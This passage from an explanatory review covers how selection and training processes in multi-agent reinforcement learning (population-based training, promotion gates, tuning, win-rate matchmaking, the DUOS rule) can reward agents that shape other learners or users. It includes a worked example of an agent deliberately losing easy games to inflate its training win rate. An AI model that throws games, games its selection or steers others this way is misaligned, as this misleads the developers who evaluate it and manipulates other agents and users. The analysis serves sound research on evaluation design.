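Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows. But the agent gets most of its experience of each action during periods when it mostly takes that action. If it spends equal time mostly cooperating and mostly defecting, its overall average reward is about −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting, so cooperating looks better and the agent returns to it. Its occasional random defections then earn 0.45 on average and slowly raise its estimate for defecting. When that estimate passes the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly, its reward falls, and the estimate for defecting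 drops again. In the runs that failed the test, both estimates hovered around −0.07.

A theorem by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues suggests that such an agent never settles on cooperation. They prove that learners of this general kind, which choose actions by estimated value, can converge only to a policy whose actions are optimal given that policy. Steady cooperation isn't such a policy, because an agent that always cooperates could gain 0.5 by defecting. If the theorem covers this test, the agents must either keep switching or eventually settle on defection. Krueger and colleagues say they haven't proved that the cooperation lasts.

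Later work has extended these questions more than it has repeated the tests. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners in self-play can, under broad conditions, learn to cooperate instead of always defecting. They learn Pavlov, a strategy that repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. Pavlov responds to the previous round, which the agents in Krueger and colleagues' test could not see, so the result supports the general possibility of cooperation but doesn't replicate that test.

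*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a post by one of the test's creators, proposes trying the test on language models but reports no results. The test was designed to evaluate learning algorithms, so applying it to an already trained model requires some way to tell the model its goal. A model might also cooperate only because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text. A commenter suggests using an invented language to make imitation less likely.

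### Swapping the environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which they run one copy of the environment per learner and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place. Since selection compares learners with one another, cooperating lowers the learner's own chance of being copied. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to an environment it has left before the next selection.

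Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level without selection in both tests, and Q-learning agents no longer cooperated most of the time in any run. The main exceptions were small groups with short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain these cases, which possibly occur because copying soon fills a small group with near-identical agents, so a cooperator often takes over an environment from another copy of itself.

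The same remedy failed in a news recommendation simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Each of 20 recommenders learned to predict clicks, and population-based training selected among them by accuracy every ten steps.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. Their interests drifted further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Some of this drift could have come from better recommendations, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift above 60 per cent accuracy and with less drift at low accuracy.

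Selection changed the users about as fast and as much with context swapping as without it. Without selection, swapping mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this task, because the audiences come to differ and a recommender that works for one may not work for another.

The same difficulty could arise with co-learners. Swapping partners between selections would stop an agent from keeping the benefit of having taught one of them. In the Up/Down game, if every A met the partner that had learned to play Right, an ordinary A would earn 400 in that phase and the A that finished on Down would earn 399, so selection would favour the ordinary A. But if the partners have specialised differently, swapping them also changes the task each agent has to learn.

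### Promotion and tuning

The tests suggest that other common ways of choosing between agents carry similar risks. The examples in this part and the next are inferred from how these methods work, not from experiments.

A promotion gate is a rule that lets an agent replace the current best version, or join a pool, once its results are good enough. If the gate measures an agent's results against its own training partner, the agent can pass by weakening that partner during training. Such a gate would promote the language-model shaper that won almost every round of matching pennies, but the shaper's score against the learner it trained with doesn't show how well it would do against other opponents.

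An agent's results can also affect when its opponents enter the pool. In AlphaStar's league, a main exploiter entered when it beat all the main agents often enough or when it reached a time limit. A main agent could therefore bring an exploiter's entry forward by losing more games, but it could not delay entry past the time limit by winning.

Tuning can favour influence without copying any learned behaviour. Suppose both players in the Up/Down game keep learning, and A starts on Down. With an ordinary learning rate, A soon switches to Up, B settles on Left, and A earns 2 per episode. With a learning rate near zero, A stays on Down long enough for B to learn Right, and A earns 3. A developer who tunes A's learning rate for its final reward would choose the slower learner. It earns more because its slowness changed what B learned, not because it plays the game better, since Up earns more than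 Down against any fixed opponent.

Tuning probably has a weaker effect than population-based training, which copies parameters many times in a run, because tuning can affect an agent's behaviour only through its settings.

A developer could remove this advantage by testing every candidate against the same opponents, none of which had trained with any of the candidates. The A that plays Up would then win the comparison by 1 point per episode, whichever opponents the developer chose. This test would work even if the candidates had trained with live partners. It would not undo what those partners had learned, and repeated selection against the same test opponents would favour agents that had overfitted to those opponents.

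### When results decide the next opponent

Matchmaking based on win rates can connect an agent's episodes even if every opponent is frozen. Suppose an agent faces two frozen opponents, one weak and one strong, and the matchmaker picks each in proportion to how often the agent loses to it, a simple version of AlphaStar's rule. At its best, the agent beats the weak opponent 95 per cent of the time and the strong one 30 per cent. If it lost more often to the weak opponent, it would meet that opponent more often:

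| | Plays its best | Loses more to the weak opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against the weak opponent | 95% | 70% |
| Wins against the strong opponent | 30% | 30% |
| Share of games against the weak opponent | 7% | 30% |
| Average win rate in training | 34% | 42% |
| Average win rate if it met both equally | 62.5% | 50% |

Deliberately losing some of the easy games raises the agent's average win rate from 34 to 42 per cent. The influence works through the matchmaker's records, and freezing the opponents doesn't block it. Strictly speaking, this isn't the cross-episode channel, because no other learner changes.

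Ordinary updates would not teach the agent to do this, because each thrown game earns less reward than a win. But a developer who selected agents by average training win rate would favour the one that loses more easy games. An agent that had forgotten how to beat the weak opponent would have the same advantage as one that lost deliberately. Judging agents on an equal number of games against each opponent would reverse the ranking, as the bottom row shows, and the matchmaker could still choose training games by difficulty.

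How agents are paired can affect what they learn even if the pairing ignores their results. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) simulated 1,000 selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the simulation paired them at random before every learning step, their average payoff first fell and then rose to 3, the reward for mutual cooperation. No agent had a regular partner to steer, so cooperation among agents that change partners is not, by itself, evidence that any of them has learned to influence the others.

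### DUOS

DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), a learning rule trained by Lee and colleagues, is a recent example of influence produced by an outer process. The outer process scores the rule by how well the network it updates does over a lifetime of 100 matches. It adds random noise to the updates, plays four lifetimes from the same starting policies, and reinforces the changes in each lifetime that led to better later results than in the other three. It doesn't differentiate through the opponent's learning, and the finished rule uses only its own payoffs and the moves in its own games.

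Lee and colleagues tested DUOS against a naive learner in a prisoner's dilemma where each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and a lone defector got 5. Each lifetime had 50 matches of 20 rounds. Both players began by cooperating about half the time. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

To find out whether DUOS's final strategy alone explained this, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with that strategy fixed from the first match:

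| | DUOS keeps updating | Final strategy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner's cooperation, last match | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's reward per round, last match | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's reward per round, whole lifetime | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Naive learner's reward per round, whole lifetime | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The naive learner learned to defect against the final strategy. DUOS had gained its advantage by changing its play as the opponent learned. This suggests that a checkpoint pool could remove much of DUOS's influence by storing only its playing network, at least if the snapshot came from the end of a lifetime. A snapshot that included the learning rule could start shaping opponents again.

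In the control, Lee and colleagues froze DUOS and let the opponent learn, so it doesn't show what happens when the opponent is frozen. The training didn't test this either, because most of the opponents were still learning:

| Opponent in training | At first | After adding exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of DUOS | 40% | 30% |
| Naive learners | 40% | 25% |
| Trained exploiters | None | 30% |
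| Hand-written strategies | 20% | 15% |

At first, the hand-written strategies almost always either cooperated or defected. The later set had six types, one of which played a random strategy for up to ten matches and then became a naive learner. Opponents that learned during the lifetime made up 80 per cent of training at first and 57.5 per cent later. The exploiters' networks were fixed while DUOS trained, but before every match the exploiters read its current policy and chose their own policy in response. DUOS could therefore affect how they played in later matches without changing their weights.

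Training against exploiters cut DUOS's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither its exploitability nor its average score against other methods changed clearly. Making an agent harder to exploit thus did little to reduce what it could score against others.

When two copies of DUOS played each other, they cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds. Lee and colleagues had encouraged this by crediting each copy with the average of both copies' results during self-play training. Cooperation between copies is therefore weaker evidence of what a selfish lifetime reward produces than DUOS's treatment of the naive learner is.

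A reward over many episodes didn't always lead to shaping. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues scored a version of DUOS over 16 episodes, but it learned in almost the same way as REINFORCE and showed no sign of steering its opponent. They suspect the form of the rule was too limited, because in this game it could only scale or reverse parts of an ordinary update.
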